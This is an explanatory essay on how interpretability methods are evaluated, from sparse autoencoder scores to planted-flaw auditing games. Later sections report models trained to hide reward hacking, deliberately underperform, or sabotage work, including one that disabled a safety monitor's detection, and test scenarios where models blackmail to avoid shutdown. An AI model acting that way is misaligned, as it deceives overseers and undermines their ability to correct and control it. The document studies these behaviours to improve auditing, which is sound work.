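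An autoencoder for the newsgroup network might have several thousand features but rebuild the network's activations on one post from three of them. A researcher could read the posts that activate each of these three most strongly, then label the features "message header", "expresses doubt" and "mentions God".

Anthropic's 2023 work used a one-layer language model, and the main worry then was that the method would not scale. By May 2024, Anthropic had extracted features from a production model, which resolved that worry, but it was still unclear how good the features were.

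### The number of active features and the loss recovered

Two scores guided most of the work in this period. One is the average number of features active on a token, usually written L0. Most researchers aimed for between 20 and 200, out of a total of a few thousand to a million or more features.

The other is the share of the model's loss recovered. The researcher runs the language model, replaces the activations at one layer with the autoencoder's reconstruction, and lets the later layers compute as usual. The loss is the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. The score compares this loss with two others:

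loss recovered = (H₀ − H*) / (H₀ − H)

H is the loss of the untouched model, H* is the loss when the reconstruction replaces the activations, and H₀ is the loss when zeros replace them. The figures below are invented.

| What the later layers receive | Loss | Loss recovered |
|---|---|---|
| The real activations | 2.0 | 100% |
| Reconstruction by autoencoder A | 2.3 | (12.0 − 2.3) / (12.0 − 2.0) = 97% |
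| Reconstruction by autoencoder B | 2.6 | (12.0 − 2.6) / (12.0 − 2.0) = 94% |
| Zeros | 12.0 | 0% |

Autoencoder A lowers the typical probability of the right token by about a quarter, from 13.5% (a loss of 2.0) to 10.0% (a loss of 2.3), even though its score is nearly perfect. Autoencoder B raises the loss by twice as much and scores only three points lower. Both scores are high because the comparison is with a badly broken model, and almost any reconstruction does better. That model's loss of 12.0 is about what one would get by guessing at random among 160,000 tokens.

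*Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform* (2024) proposed measuring the damage an autoencoder does by how much training compute it cancels out. Bushnaq estimated that a language model with one of the best autoencoders of the time inserted usually predicted text no better than a model trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the compute. Loss falls more slowly as training continues, so a small rise in loss can cancel out a lot of training. Leo Gao of OpenAI agreed that the comparison with zeros gives misleadingly big numbers. Neel Nanda, who leads Google DeepMind's interpretability team, replied that the conversion into compute is hard to do well and that researchers did not know how to evaluate these autoencoders.

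The average also conceals rare failures. Suppose an autoencoder lacks a feature that matters on one token in 10,000, and the loss on that token rises by 5 as a result. The average loss rises by 0.0005, and the loss recovered in the example above falls by 0.005 percentage points. Nobody would notice such a small change when comparing autoencoders, yet a rarely used feature could be what a safety researcher is looking for.

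### How an autoencoder can score well with bad features

An autoencoder can reconstruct activations perfectly and still be useless. Karvonen and colleagues point out that an autoencoder with unlimited features could, in theory, have a separate feature for every activation it might encounter. Only one feature would be active at a time, so the autoencoder would get the best possible scores for both reconstruction and sparsity without explaining anything.

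A subtler problem, called feature absorption, occurs in real autoencoders. It arises when one concept implies another, as "pig" implies "mammal". Suppose a model represents the two concepts as directions at right angles, and a text about a pig has strength 1 in each. Two autoencoders could both reconstruct this perfectly:

- The first has a "mammal" feature and a "pig" feature, one for each direction. Both are active at strength 1, so the penalty is 2λ.
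- The second has a "pig" feature that points halfway between the two directions. This feature alone, at strength √2, gives the same reconstruction, and the penalty is about 1.41λ.

The second autoencoder has fewer active features and a lower penalty, so training favours it. But its "mammal" feature means "mammal, except pigs". In practice the exceptions can be arbitrary. Karvonen and colleagues describe a feature for words starting with S that might activate on 95% of them and miss the rest for no apparent reason. Someone reading the texts that activate the feature most would see only words starting with S and couldn't tell that it misses some.

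### Why researchers used these scores anyway

A program can compute the scores for any model without labels or human raters. Karvonen and colleagues' code takes about nine minutes per autoencoder on a single consumer graphics card. One of their more demanding tests takes 45 minutes per autoencoder, after 45 minutes of preparation, and requires a set of known facts about cities and Nobel laureates. The two usual scores, the number of features and the loss recovered, also fit on one graph, so readers could see at a glance whether a new design was an improvement.

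The main alternative to reconstruction scores was to have a language model describe each feature and then test the description, much as Bills and colleagues did for neurons. But according to Karvonen and colleagues, these description scores often failed to distinguish between autoencoder designs. Reconstruction scores did distinguish them, and researchers mostly justified new designs, of which they proposed at least half a dozen between 2023 and 2025, by better reconstruction at a given number of active features.

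Google DeepMind's team was among those that judged sparse autoencoders by reconstruction scores, a choice it later regretted. Its *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* says that the team spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders and found designs that recovered more of the loss. A perfect reconstruction would have been a clear success, but the team did not know what a smaller, nonzero error meant, or how small it needed to be.

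### Whether better scores meant better features

Karvonen and colleagues tested this directly. They trained more than 200 autoencoders of seven designs on two language models, Gemma 2 2B and the much smaller Pythia-160M, with between about 4,000 and 65,000 features each. All of them saw the same text in the same order. The researchers then compared loss recovered with seven other measures. Two of these show how such tests work:

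- *Removing a spurious correlation.* The researchers train a classifier to recognise professions from biographies in which profession and gender go together, so it learns to use gender as well. They then switch off the 20 features most closely related to gender. If the autoencoder has isolated gender in those features, the classifier should get better at recognising professions.
- *Changing one fact.* The researchers copy selected feature activations from "Tokyo" to "Paris". The model should now place Paris in Japan but still say that people there speak French.

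The clearest mismatch between reconstruction and usefulness involved Matryoshka autoencoders, which learn broad and narrow features at the same time. With fewer than 100 active features per token, they ranked fifth of the seven designs on reconstruction, so a researcher who chose by that score would have rejected them. But in the usual range of 40 to 200 active features, they were the best on five of the eight measures, including feature absorption and both of the tests above. Karvonen and colleagues reported a lead of 30 to 40% for such designs on absorption and spurious correlations.

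Size had a similar effect. As the number of features grew from 4,000 to 65,000, autoencoders of every design recovered more of the loss, and their features got better description scores. But absorption got worse, and most designs got worse at removing spurious correlations. Karvonen and colleagues suspect that larger autoencoders split a concept into many narrow features, so no small group of features covers it. Loss recovered and description scores, the two measures that need no labelled concepts, improved even as most designs got worse at separating concepts.

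Reconstruction scores still gave some guidance, since the oldest design had the worst reconstruction and also lost to other methods on five of the eight measures. Karvonen and colleagues call good reconstruction necessary but not sufficient. Their own tests are limited to concepts for which somebody has labels, a tiny fraction of what a model represents. The Matryoshka design's advantage on spurious correlations also did not appear in Pythia-160M, perhaps because such a small model represents professions and gender less clearly. The study mainly compared autoencoders with one another, but Karvonen and colleagues mention that other methods beat autoencoders on several of the tasks, which is a more serious problem than choosing the wrong design.

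### AxBench

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared sparse autoencoders with about a dozen other methods on two tasks, detecting a concept in a text and steering a model towards it. It used 500 concepts for each of two layers in both Gemma 2 2B and Gemma 2 9B. The concepts came from automated descriptions of the autoencoders' own features, which might be expected to favour the autoencoders. For each concept, a language model helped produce 144 training examples, half of which contained the concept.

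For detection, each method scores a text by how strongly the concept is present. AUROC measures performance as the chance that a random text with the concept scores higher than a random text without it, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. The test texts included difficult cases, in which a related word appears in a different sense.

To steer the model, the researchers add a direction to its activations while it answers an ordinary instruction. A language model then gives the answer separate ratings of 0, 1 or 2 for including the concept, following the instruction and reading fluently. The final score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so an answer that includes the concept but ignores the instruction scores 0. For each concept, the researchers chose the steering strength that scored best on half of the instructions and measured performance on the other half.

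| Method | Detection (0.5 to 1) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting, which simply asks a language model | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| ReFT-r1, which Wu and colleagues trained for both jobs | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Word counts | 0.914 | Not applicable |
| Autoencoder feature that the description came from | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| Autoencoder feature that best fits the training examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |

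The difference in means, about the simplest method possible, averages the activations on texts with the concept, subtracts the average on texts without it, and uses the result as a direction. It beat the autoencoders on both tasks. Prompting was far better at steering, and its lead grew with model size. Its score rose from about 0.71 on the smaller model to 1.07 on the larger one, while the autoencoders stayed at about 0.17.

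The last two rows of the table suggest that bad descriptions caused part of the problem. When Wu and colleagues ignored the descriptions and picked whichever feature best separated the training examples, detection rose from 0.695 to 0.917. Steering did not improve, so better descriptions alone would probably not have closed the gap in steering. They note that the descriptions are often about individual words and miss more abstract concepts, and that the autoencoders' results partly reflect this.

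The detection test also has a weakness. Counting words scored 0.914 on it without looking inside the model, which Wu and colleagues attribute to statistical quirks of generated text. In the training data, GPT-4o mini wrote the texts with the concept, while the Gemma model under study wrote those without it. Any method that learns from these examples can pick up differences in style, much as the newsgroup classifier learned "Posting". A feature picked by its description alone can't do this, so its lower score may be partly unfair.

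The steering result is also disputed. *Steering LLMs?* (2026) uses AxBench's ratings with labels from Stack Exchange forums, and argues that sparse autoencoders can outperform simple baselines on Gemma 2 9B. The original finding is therefore best read as a result about the particular autoencoders and descriptions tested. It still shows that high reconstruction scores did not guarantee useful steering, because Wu and colleagues used what they considered the best autoencoders available for these models.

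### Probing

A probe is a simple classifier trained to read a property from a model's activations. An ordinary linear probe gives a weight to each of the thousands of numbers in the activation. When examples are few or labels are wrong, it can easily fit chance patterns in the training data. A probe that uses only a handful of autoencoder features has fewer chances to do so, and it should be more accurate under these conditions if the features match real concepts.

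Kantamneni and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, tested this idea on a large collection of datasets under difficult conditions, such as scarce or mislabelled examples. Autoencoder probes sometimes performed best on individual datasets, but any reasonable method will occasionally do so given enough datasets. The researchers therefore asked whether adding autoencoders to a set of standard methods improved results. They found no way of doing this that consistently beat a combination of the standard methods alone.

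This is a fairer test than comparing single methods, since a specialised tool may be useful even if it usually performs worse. Kantamneni and colleagues do not rule out that autoencoders help with other tasks, but the results were more negative than those the same group had posted some months earlier. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* adds that reconstruction loss may be a poor guide to performance on the tasks researchers care about, because newer designs had improved it without a matching improvement in probing.

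### Google DeepMind's decision

In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported a test closer to a real safety problem. The task was to detect harmful intent in users' prompts, including prompts that use a jailbreak to disguise it. A useful detector has to work on new jailbreaks, so the researchers kept some kinds of jailbreak out of the training data and tested on those. They expected a probe built on a few autoencoder features to generalise better, because it should be less likely to rely on superficial details of the jailbreaks in training.

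The autoencoder probes did worse than ordinary linear probes, which performed almost perfectly and needed very little compute. Another method could hardly have improved on that baseline, but this doesn't explain why the autoencoder probes did worse. The autoencoders may have lost relevant information in the reconstruction error, or spread it over more features than the probes could use.

Because of this result and others like it, the team stopped treating basic research on sparse autoencoders as a priority. Google DeepMind later explained that the team thought the technique had some use, but not enough to justify the amount of work the field was putting into it. The team also doubted that it could have reached this conclusion confidently from reconstruction scores. The decision became part of a broader change in how the team chose its research, but the argument about autoencoders does not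 depend on that change. Representing activations closely is no reason to use an elaborate method for a task that a simpler method does better.

### The defence that autoencoders are for discovery

AxBench, the probing studies and the jailbreak test all begin with somebody naming a concept and collecting examples of it. A method that learns from those examples has a large advantage over one that never saw them. An autoencoder learns its features from unlabelled text, so it might reveal a concept that nobody thought to look for.

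If the owner of the newsgroup network already suspects that it relies on message headers, they can train a probe on posts with and without headers and don't need an autoencoder. An owner without that suspicion would not know which probe to train, but would have a reason to investigate if an autoencoder's "message header" feature were active on nearly every post that the network labels as atheist. A score for detecting headers would not capture this benefit, because computing the score requires knowing about the headers in advance.

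Google DeepMind's team accepts this defence. Its examples include features that revealed whether a model knows facts about a person or thing, and signs that models plan ahead while writing. Researchers have also used autoencoders to uncover a goal that colleagues had hidden in a model. Wu and colleagues likewise concede that their preferred methods require knowing the concepts beforehand, and suggest the two kinds of method could complement each other.

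These examples show that discovery is possible, but they leave out the investigations that led nowhere, and they don't show that a simpler method would have missed the same things. Kantamneni and colleagues found that autoencoders at first seemed good at finding spurious correlations and poor-quality datasets, which is close to what the newsgroup owner needs, but they then got similar results with simple methods that did not use autoencoders. Discovery may well be the best use for these tools, but it needs a comparison with baselines as much as detection does.

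A newer kind of autoencoder shows how the role of reconstruction has changed. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, replace the list of features with a written description. One copy of the language model turns an activation into text, and another turns the text back into an activation. Training rewards the pair for accurate reconstruction, with no explicit reward for readable or true text. The descriptions nevertheless became more informative during training in all three models the researchers examined.

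In this case, better reconstruction and more informative explanations went together, at least during training. But Fraser-Taliente and colleagues based their case on tests of whether the descriptions helped investigators find problems in models, rather than on reconstruction, and compared the results with baselines. Work on the original kind of autoencoder has also continued. The June 2026 edition of *Circuits Updates*, for example, includes preliminary work on autoencoders that summarise a whole turn of a conversation.

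### Neurons as a baseline without training

Researchers adopted sparse autoencoders partly because neurons seemed too hard to interpret, so neurons are an obvious baseline. On the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, autoencoder features had already done no better than neurons at locating the variables of an algorithm. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) suggests one reason for such results. Transcoders, which are closely related to autoencoders, learn to reproduce what an MLP block computes, and the paper reports that many of their features mostly duplicate neurons the model already had.

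In the second part of their study, from November 2026, Shone and Dunlap tested neurons on practical tasks. When a neuron in an MLP block activates, it multiplies a fixed list of numbers by the strength of its activation and adds the result to the model's running representation of the token. A neuron can therefore be used for both of AxBench's tasks, with its activation as a detector and the fixed list as a direction for steering. The first part of the study had found that this list keeps roughly the same meaning across most layers.

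To find a neuron for a concept, they used a Claude agent or a simple similarity search. Either one chose on the basis of the passages that activate each neuron most, automated descriptions, and the J-lens readings of what the neuron contributes to the output. The results depended on the job:

- *Detecting harmful text.* The neurons generally did better than searching for keywords or for similar text, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples.
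- *Steering.* The neurons did about as well as trained methods.
- *Auditing.* Comparing each neuron in a fine-tuned model with the same neuron in the original helped an auditor find behaviours that researchers had trained into the model.

As in 2025, detection works best with labelled examples when they are available. Without labels, the neurons are a serious alternative to an autoencoder because they need no further training, although someone must first produce the descriptions and compute the J-lens readings. Tigges and colleagues have made such descriptions accurate enough that their system could use them to write texts that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens.

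Shone and Dunlap also used neurons to examine unlearning, which is meant to remove dangerous knowledge from a model. They studied public models that other researchers had trained to forget hazardous cybersecurity material, and most of the methods they tested appeared to hide the knowledge without removing it. This also affects how to interpret SAEBench's unlearning measure, which sets features to negative values and counts a success if the model then fails questions about dangerous biology but still answers other questions. A low score on the biology questions shows that the model no longer gives the answers, but someone who undoes the intervention may get them back.

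## Finding flaws that researchers planted

Examples of what sparse autoencoders have discovered can't show how often such searches miss something. To count the misses, a researcher has to know what was there to find. One way is to plant a flaw by deliberately training it into a model, then test whether people who haven't been told what it is can find it.

### How a planted flaw works as an answer key

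Ribeiro and colleagues' classifier relied on the word "Posting" by accident. A researcher could plant the same flaw in the newsgroup network by adding "Posting" to nearly all the atheist posts and none of the Christian ones before training it. Adding the word to new Christian posts would confirm that it changes the network's answer. The researcher would then give the network to colleagues and ask them what is wrong with it.

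How hard the flaw is to find depends on how the researcher designs the test. The colleagues might know that a single word is responsible, or only that something may be wrong. They might have the training posts, the network's weights, or just its answers. The researcher also has to decide whether colleagues who answer "something in the header" have found the flaw, or whether they must name "Posting".

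The answer key covers only the planted flaw. If the colleagues report that the network also relies on the names of frequent posters, the researcher can't use the key to check whether they are right.

### Planted shortcuts in image classifiers

In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) trained a network to tell birds from dogs, using images that placed every bird in front of a sky and every dog in front of a bamboo forest. The network then gave the matching label to 97% of skies and forests with no animal in them, so it had learned the backgrounds.

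The researchers compared saliency maps from 15 methods with an ideal map that marked the whole background and none of the animal. On a scale where 1 means identical, thirteen methods scored between 0.44 and 0.70. VarGrad and SmoothGrad-Squared, which had done so well on ROAR, scored below 0.08. But VarGrad scored highest, at 0.98, when the researchers used a second ideal map, which weighted the background by the scores it received when no animal was present. Even with a planted flaw, researchers can know that a network uses the background without knowing which parts it uses, so they still have some doubt about the correct map.

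In the same study, 54 people acted as quality testers and rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed classifier for sale. With gradient maps, the median rating was 4 for a sound model and 2 for one that relied on backgrounds. With Integrated Gradients, it was 3 for both. Most participants noticed that the maps for the flawed model highlighted the wrong things, yet some recommended it anyway. They rejected models trained on mislabelled pictures more firmly, but mainly because they could see that the predictions were wrong. Testers could not use wrong predictions to find a shortcut that works on all the available data.

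Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, examined what happens when the searcher doesn't know which flaw to look for. They planted a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background in X-rays and dog photographs. In the X-rays of hands, for example, the tag appeared only on those of children who had not reached puberty. They checked each model with a score:

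spurious score = P(the model chooses the flawed class once the artefact is added | it chose another class before)

A model counted as flawed if it scored above 0.85 for an artefact, and as sound if it scored below 0.1 for every artefact.

When an X-ray contained the tag, Guided Backprop's map for the flawed model was close to the ideal one, with a similarity of 0.81. But an engineer who doesn't know about the tag may look only at X-rays without it. On those, Guided Backprop's maps for the flawed and sound models had a similarity of 0.75, so the engineer would see little sign of the flaw. The maps also raised false alarms by partly highlighting the tag even for the sound model, which ignored it. No attribution method reliably revealed the blur.

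The 2022 study also included 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model before. Only some of them were warned about the possible artefacts. The table gives their median ratings, again from 1 to 5.

| What participants saw | Flawed model, no warning | Flawed model, warning | Sound model, no warning | Sound model, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictions only | 4 | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| SmoothGrad maps | 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
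| The most influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV scores | 3 | 2 | 4 | 3 |

Only people who had both the warning and TCAV rejected the flawed model. TCAV measures how sensitive a model's prediction of a class is to a concept the user supplies, so it can expose the model's reliance on a hospital tag only if the user thinks to test for tags.

### Trojans in image classifiers

A flaw may also depend on something absent from the investigator's data. Casper, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, imitated this with *trojans*, which make a network give a particular wrong answer whenever a trigger is present. They planted twelve in one ImageNet classifier by tampering with a small share of its training images. Four triggers were small pasted pictures, such as a smiley. Four were visual styles, such as jellybeans, applied to the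 whole image. The other four were ordinary objects. For instance, the network learned to label some photographs containing a fork as a cicada.

Attribution methods can highlight a trigger only in an image that already contains it. Even with such images, most of the 16 methods tested barely beat an edge detector, if at all. Casper and colleagues therefore concentrated on feature synthesis, which builds new images that push the network towards a chosen class. If a fork is the planted trigger for "cicada", images built to push the network towards that class might show something like a fork.

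For each of nine synthesis methods, 100 people looked at ten images per trojan and picked the trigger from eight options. People using the best method were right 49% of the time, compared with 12.5% for random guessing. A tenth group, which saw the images from all nine methods, did slightly better than the best single method, but the difference was not statistically significant. No method worked for the style triggers.

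The task was easier than a real search, because the synthesis methods started from the class that the trojan made the network predict. Without that information, someone would have to examine images for all 1,000 classes. Casper and colleagues also warned that planting a trojan creates an unusually strong link between the trigger and the network's answer, so trojans may be much easier to find than natural bugs.

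They then invited others to do better, and *The SaTML 2024 CNN Interpretability Competition* (Casper, Yun and colleagues, 2024) reports the results. One entry beat the 49% record. Entrants also had to name four secret triggers without a list of options. Two of the five entries found all four (a spoon, a carrot, a chair and a potted plant), two found three, and one found only the spoon. The style triggers remained hard to find.

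Both entries that found every secret trigger compared the network with a clean one. One of them, TextCAVs, ranked concepts by how much more they affected the trojaned network than they affected an ordinary ImageNet classifier. The comparison is a sensible way to win the competition, but an investigator may not have a clean version of a network whose flaws arose naturally. The organisers described finding trojans as a "basic sanity check".

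### Models with a known circuit

Researchers can also plant a whole mechanism, then check whether methods for finding circuits recover it. *Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) introduced a compiler that turns a short program into the weights of a transformer, the kind of network behind language models. One program calculates what fraction of the tokens so far are "x". In the compiled model, an MLP block marks each "x" with a 1 and an attention head averages the marks. Because the weights come from the program instead of training, researchers know what every component does.

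Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) pointed out in *InterpBench* that compiled models are very unlike trained ones. Most of a compiled model's weights and activations are zero, so a method that works on it may fail on ordinary networks. Gupta and colleagues instead trained 86 small models, each to follow a known circuit. Eighty-five of the circuits came from Tracr programs, and the other was a simplified version of the circuit that Wang and colleagues had proposed for the "Mary and John" task.

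Their training method uses activation patching and imposes two requirements:

- If a component has a job in the circuit, replacing its activation with one from another input must change the output just as replacing the corresponding step of the program would.
- If a component has no job, replacing its activation must not change the output.

An earlier training method imposed only the first requirement, and components outside the intended circuit affected the output. The final models met both requirements in every validation test. But when Gupta and colleagues replaced activations with zero, some components outside the circuit affected the output. They concede that the circuits may therefore not be entirely correct, although many researchers consider zero ablation unreliable. Whether the intended circuits appear correct thus depends on the kind of ablation, as do the circuit scores that Miller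 and colleagues examined.

Gupta and colleagues ran five circuit-finding methods on 16 of the models. One called ACDC, which tests connections by intervening on them, clearly beat another called subnetwork probing. An earlier comparison, which relied largely on circuits that people had worked out by hand, found little difference between the two. Part of the new gap may arise because subnetwork probing relies on gradients, and these models had very small ones, possibly because they had been trained to perfection. But another method that uses gradients did about as well as ACDC, so small gradients can't be a problem for every such method.

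These models are tiny, and each does only one task. Gupta and colleagues argue that a method that fails on them will not give faithful results on large language models either. That is plausible for most failures, but not for failures caused by the unusual gradients.

### Auditing games

For safety, the most worrying flaws are goals or habits that a model conceals. In an auditing game, one team trains such a flaw into a model and other teams, who don't know what it is, try to find it. Marks and colleagues proposed the format in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). They trained a model to pursue reward hacking, which means exploiting errors in how its answers are scored, and to conceal that goal. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues report in *AuditBench* (2026) that three of the four teams found the goal. They also mention a later game in which investigators who could only prompt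 the models failed to identify those that were deliberately underperforming.

Three successes out of four is encouraging, but with so few teams the 95% confidence interval for the success rate runs from about 19% to 99%. The game is also hard to repeat. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (Bricken, Wang and colleagues, 2025) explains that people can't replay a game once they know the answer, their skill varies, and there are too few experts for statistically meaningful results.

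Bricken and colleagues replaced the human teams with agents, language models that can use tools and investigate on their own. TaoDaily's *Anthropic unveils 'auditing agents' to test for AI misalignment* reports that the investigator agent found the root cause of a planted flaw in 10 to 13% of runs, or 42% when the researchers pooled findings from different runs. Bricken and colleagues report that a red-teaming agent, which probes a model with hundreds of conversations in parallel, uncovered 7 of 10 planted behaviours. Researchers have since used the number of planted flaws found to score interpretability tools, including the natural language autoencoders of Fraser-Taliente and colleagues.

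### AuditBench and the gap between tools and agents

AuditBench made these experiments much larger. Sheshadri and colleagues trained versions of Llama 3.3 70B, an open language model from Meta, to each have one of 14 behaviours. One version flatters its users, one subtly favours Russia's interests in discussions of policy, and one fakes solutions to impossible programming problems by writing in the expected test results. The researchers planted each behaviour in two ways, using either example conversations that demonstrate it or 40,000 invented documents that describe it. The models often admitted the behaviour when asked, so the researchers also trained them to conceal it. The milder form of this training used examples of good concealment, and the stronger form also penalised revealing answers. This gave 56 models (14 × 2 × 2).

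The investigator was an agent built on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model by the standards of 2026. In each run, it could chat with the target model and use one extra tool, and then it made ten guesses about the planted flaw. A run counted as a success if another language model judged any guess correct. The agent did 16 runs on each target with each tool.

Three of the tools prompt the target in unusual ways. Text completion has it continue raw text outside the chat format, prefilling supplies the opening words of its answer, and user sampling has it write the user's next message.

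| What the agent had besides ordinary chat | Runs that found the behaviour |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| Text completion, prefilling or user sampling, with prompts written by the agent | 34.5 to 35.0% |
| The same three tools, with many prompts from another language model | 51.6 to 58.0% |
| Reports from Petri, a separate auditing program | 30.9% |
| Steering the target towards honesty | 22.3% |

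Interpretability tools helped in some cases. Tools that read or change activations raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on models that were trained on documents and given the milder concealment training. When the concealment training was stronger, these tools lowered the rate by 3 to 4 percentage points. Sparse autoencoders gave little benefit overall.

An autoencoder helped substantially in one case. For a model that was sceptical of AI regulation, the agent found the behaviour in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone and in 8 of 16 with an autoencoder, whose features pointed to AI governance. Prefilling and text completion, with prompts from another model, each revealed the same behaviour in 15 of 16 runs, so the autoencoder result looks like a good example of discovery only if it is reported without them.

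Some tools produced useful evidence when tested alone but did not help the agent. Sheshadri and colleagues call this the tool-to-agent gap and offer three explanations for it:

- *Agents neglect good tools.* In two thirds of the runs that offered text completion, the agent never used it. With prefilling, it often supplied words that the target would probably have said anyway.
- *Noisy tools distract them.* Steering towards honesty often made a model admit to misbehaviour that it didn't have, and the agent pursued these false leads.
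- *Evidence is not yet a hypothesis.* For the model that faked programming solutions, autoencoder features pointed to the format of competitive programming problems. The agent then asked generic questions about coding and never tested for faked results.

The gap means that a tool can pass a test of its output without improving an investigation, and that the benchmark scores a tool and an agent together. A more capable agent might make better use of the same autoencoder, and Sheshadri and colleagues suggest that the gap may narrow as agents improve.

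An experiment at Anthropic suggests that human investigators still add something. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three versions of Claude to sabotage the company's work and mixed them with two harmless versions. An automated agent produced about 2,100 test conversations. In one, a saboteur supposed to repair a crashing safety monitor instead switched off the monitor's detection of misaligned behaviour. A researcher who normally reviews such results for new Claude models had two hours to review these.

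The researcher classified all five models correctly, which had a 1 in 32 chance of happening by coin toss. The agent's summary identified only the most blatant saboteur. The agent had also flagged damning conversations with the other two saboteurs, but averaging over thousands of conversations obscured them. The researcher found them by reading the highest-scoring conversations.

The saboteurs had not been trained to hide, and Treutlein and colleagues name concealment and evaluation awareness as what to test next. Their audit examined the models' behaviour but not their activations. For flaws this obvious, an interpretability method would have to do better than this behavioural audit.

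### From planted flaws to natural ones

Researchers run these experiments to learn how well a method would find flaws that nobody planted. Several features of planting make the inference from planted flaws to unplanted ones uncertain.

Planting a flaw can leave traces that have little to do with how the flaw works. Sheshadri and colleagues cite work by Minder and colleagues in which an agent compared a model's activations before and after a short, narrow round of training. The agent inferred the subject of that training much more accurately than agents that could only prompt the model. AuditBench's results suggest the same problem. Text completion, with prompts from another model, found the planted behaviour in over 80% of runs on models trained on documents. That training consisted of continuing documents, so the tool may partly have been recovering the training text. On the hardest models,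 which were trained on conversations and had the stronger concealment training, no tool improved on chat by more than 2.1 percentage points. A natural flaw that emerged gradually from a huge amount of varied data might leave no such traces.

Access to the training data can make the task easier still. Anyone with Ribeiro and colleagues' newsgroup posts could find the link between "Posting" and atheism by counting words, without examining the classifier. Similarly, searchers could read about the behaviour in AuditBench's invented documents if they had them. When searchers have the data, an experiment therefore needs a text search as a baseline. Otherwise, the interpretability tool may get credit for finding flaws that can be found from the data alone.

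A copy of the model without the planted flaw gives similar help. The two best competition entries used one, and so did Shone and Dunlap when they compared neurons before and after fine-tuning. Developers keep earlier versions of their models, so this comparison can be realistic, but it is useful only if the flaw appeared between the two versions.

Searchers in these experiments also tend to know that there is something to find. The AuditBench agent was told that the model had a planted behaviour, which was true of every model, and wrong guesses weren't penalised as long as one of the ten was right. In a real audit, there may be nothing wrong with the model. Expecting a flaw can also lead people to underrate a sound model. In the 2022 study by Adebayo and colleagues, people who saw only predictions gave the sound model a median rating of 4 without the warning and 3 with it. Treutlein and colleagues'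 two harmless models are valuable because a searcher who accused every model would have failed.

Researchers can plant only flaws that they can already describe. *Towards Alignment Auditing as a Numbers-Go-Up Science* (Marks, 2025) called for auditing to become a field that progresses by improving measurable scores. The AI researcher Richard Ngo objected in a comment that great science comes from new concepts, which nobody can compare numerically with the old ones. A benchmark of planted flaws can still show which of two tools is better at finding a known kind of flaw, but it will not include flaws that researchers need a new concept to describe.

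Even without these problems, small numbers limit what one can conclude. Suppose a method finds 9 of 10 planted flaws. The lower end of the usual 95% interval is the success rate p at which a result this good would occur only 2.5% of the time:

10p⁹(1 − p) + p¹⁰ = 0.025, which gives p ≈ 0.55

If a tool finds nine of ten planted flaws, its true success rate could be anywhere from about 55% to 99.7%. Finding 90 of 100 would narrow that range to between 82% and 95%. Searching for the same ten flaws repeatedly would not do this, because it gives little information about other flaws. AuditBench, for example, has almost 900 runs for each tool but only 14 behaviours.

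The calculation also treats the planted flaws as a random sample of the flaws that matter, which they are not. To see what is at stake, suppose an auditor thinks there is a 20% chance that a model has a serious flaw, then searches and finds nothing. If the method never raises false alarms, the remaining chance of a flaw is

0.2 × (1 − s) / (0.2 × (1 − s) + 0.8)

where s is the share of *natural* flaws that the method finds.

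| Share of natural flaws that the method finds | Chance of a flaw after finding nothing |
|---|---|
| 90% | 2.4% |
| 55% | 10% |
| 20% | 17% |

In the first row, the search is strong evidence that the model is safe, while in the last it hardly changes the auditor's mind. Finding 9 of 10 planted flaws is compatible with all three rows, because natural flaws may be much harder to find than planted ones. Planting more flaws of the same kind would not show which row is right.

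## Evidence from audits of released models

Auditors of released models look for flaws left by ordinary training. Because nobody planted these flaws, auditors have no known answer to check a finding against. They have to support it in other ways, for instance by changing the model's behaviour as the finding predicts, or by tracing a fault to bad training data. Since 2025, Anthropic has included interpretability in some of its pre-release audits.

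### Evaluation awareness in Claude Sonnet 4.5

The system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5, the safety document released with the model, describes what Anthropic believed was the first audit of a leading language model to examine its internals. The model had done very well on the ordinary tests. One set puts the model in a fictional company where it can do harm for its own benefit, for example by blackmailing an executive to avoid being shut down. Earlier Claude models often took such opportunities, but Sonnet 4.5 acted deceptively in 2 of about 52,000 runs.

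But the model also remarked far more often than its predecessors that it might be in a test, and models rarely misbehave after making such a remark. Discarding the runs that contain these remarks wouldn't help if the model also had suspicions it did not voice. Fortune (2025) reported that Apollo Research, an outside group that tested the model, could not rule out that evaluation awareness partly explained the low rate of deception.

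Anthropic's researchers looked in the model's activations for signs that it represented tests as artificial. Using a sparse autoencoder, they compared the finished model with a version from earlier in training. Features for fake, fictional or machine-generated content were among those whose activations had grown most on tests of misconduct. For one set of tests, they measured activations only on the prompts, so the model's remarks about testing could not explain the growth. Activations of these features hardly changed on ordinary documents.

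A comparison of outputs pointed the same way. For each possible next token, the researchers took the raw scores of Sonnet 4.5 and of its predecessor, Sonnet 4, and exaggerated the difference:

amplified score = new + α × (new − old)

The amplified model is identical to Sonnet 4.5 at α = 0. At α = 1, it mentioned testing more frequently, and often earlier in its answer.

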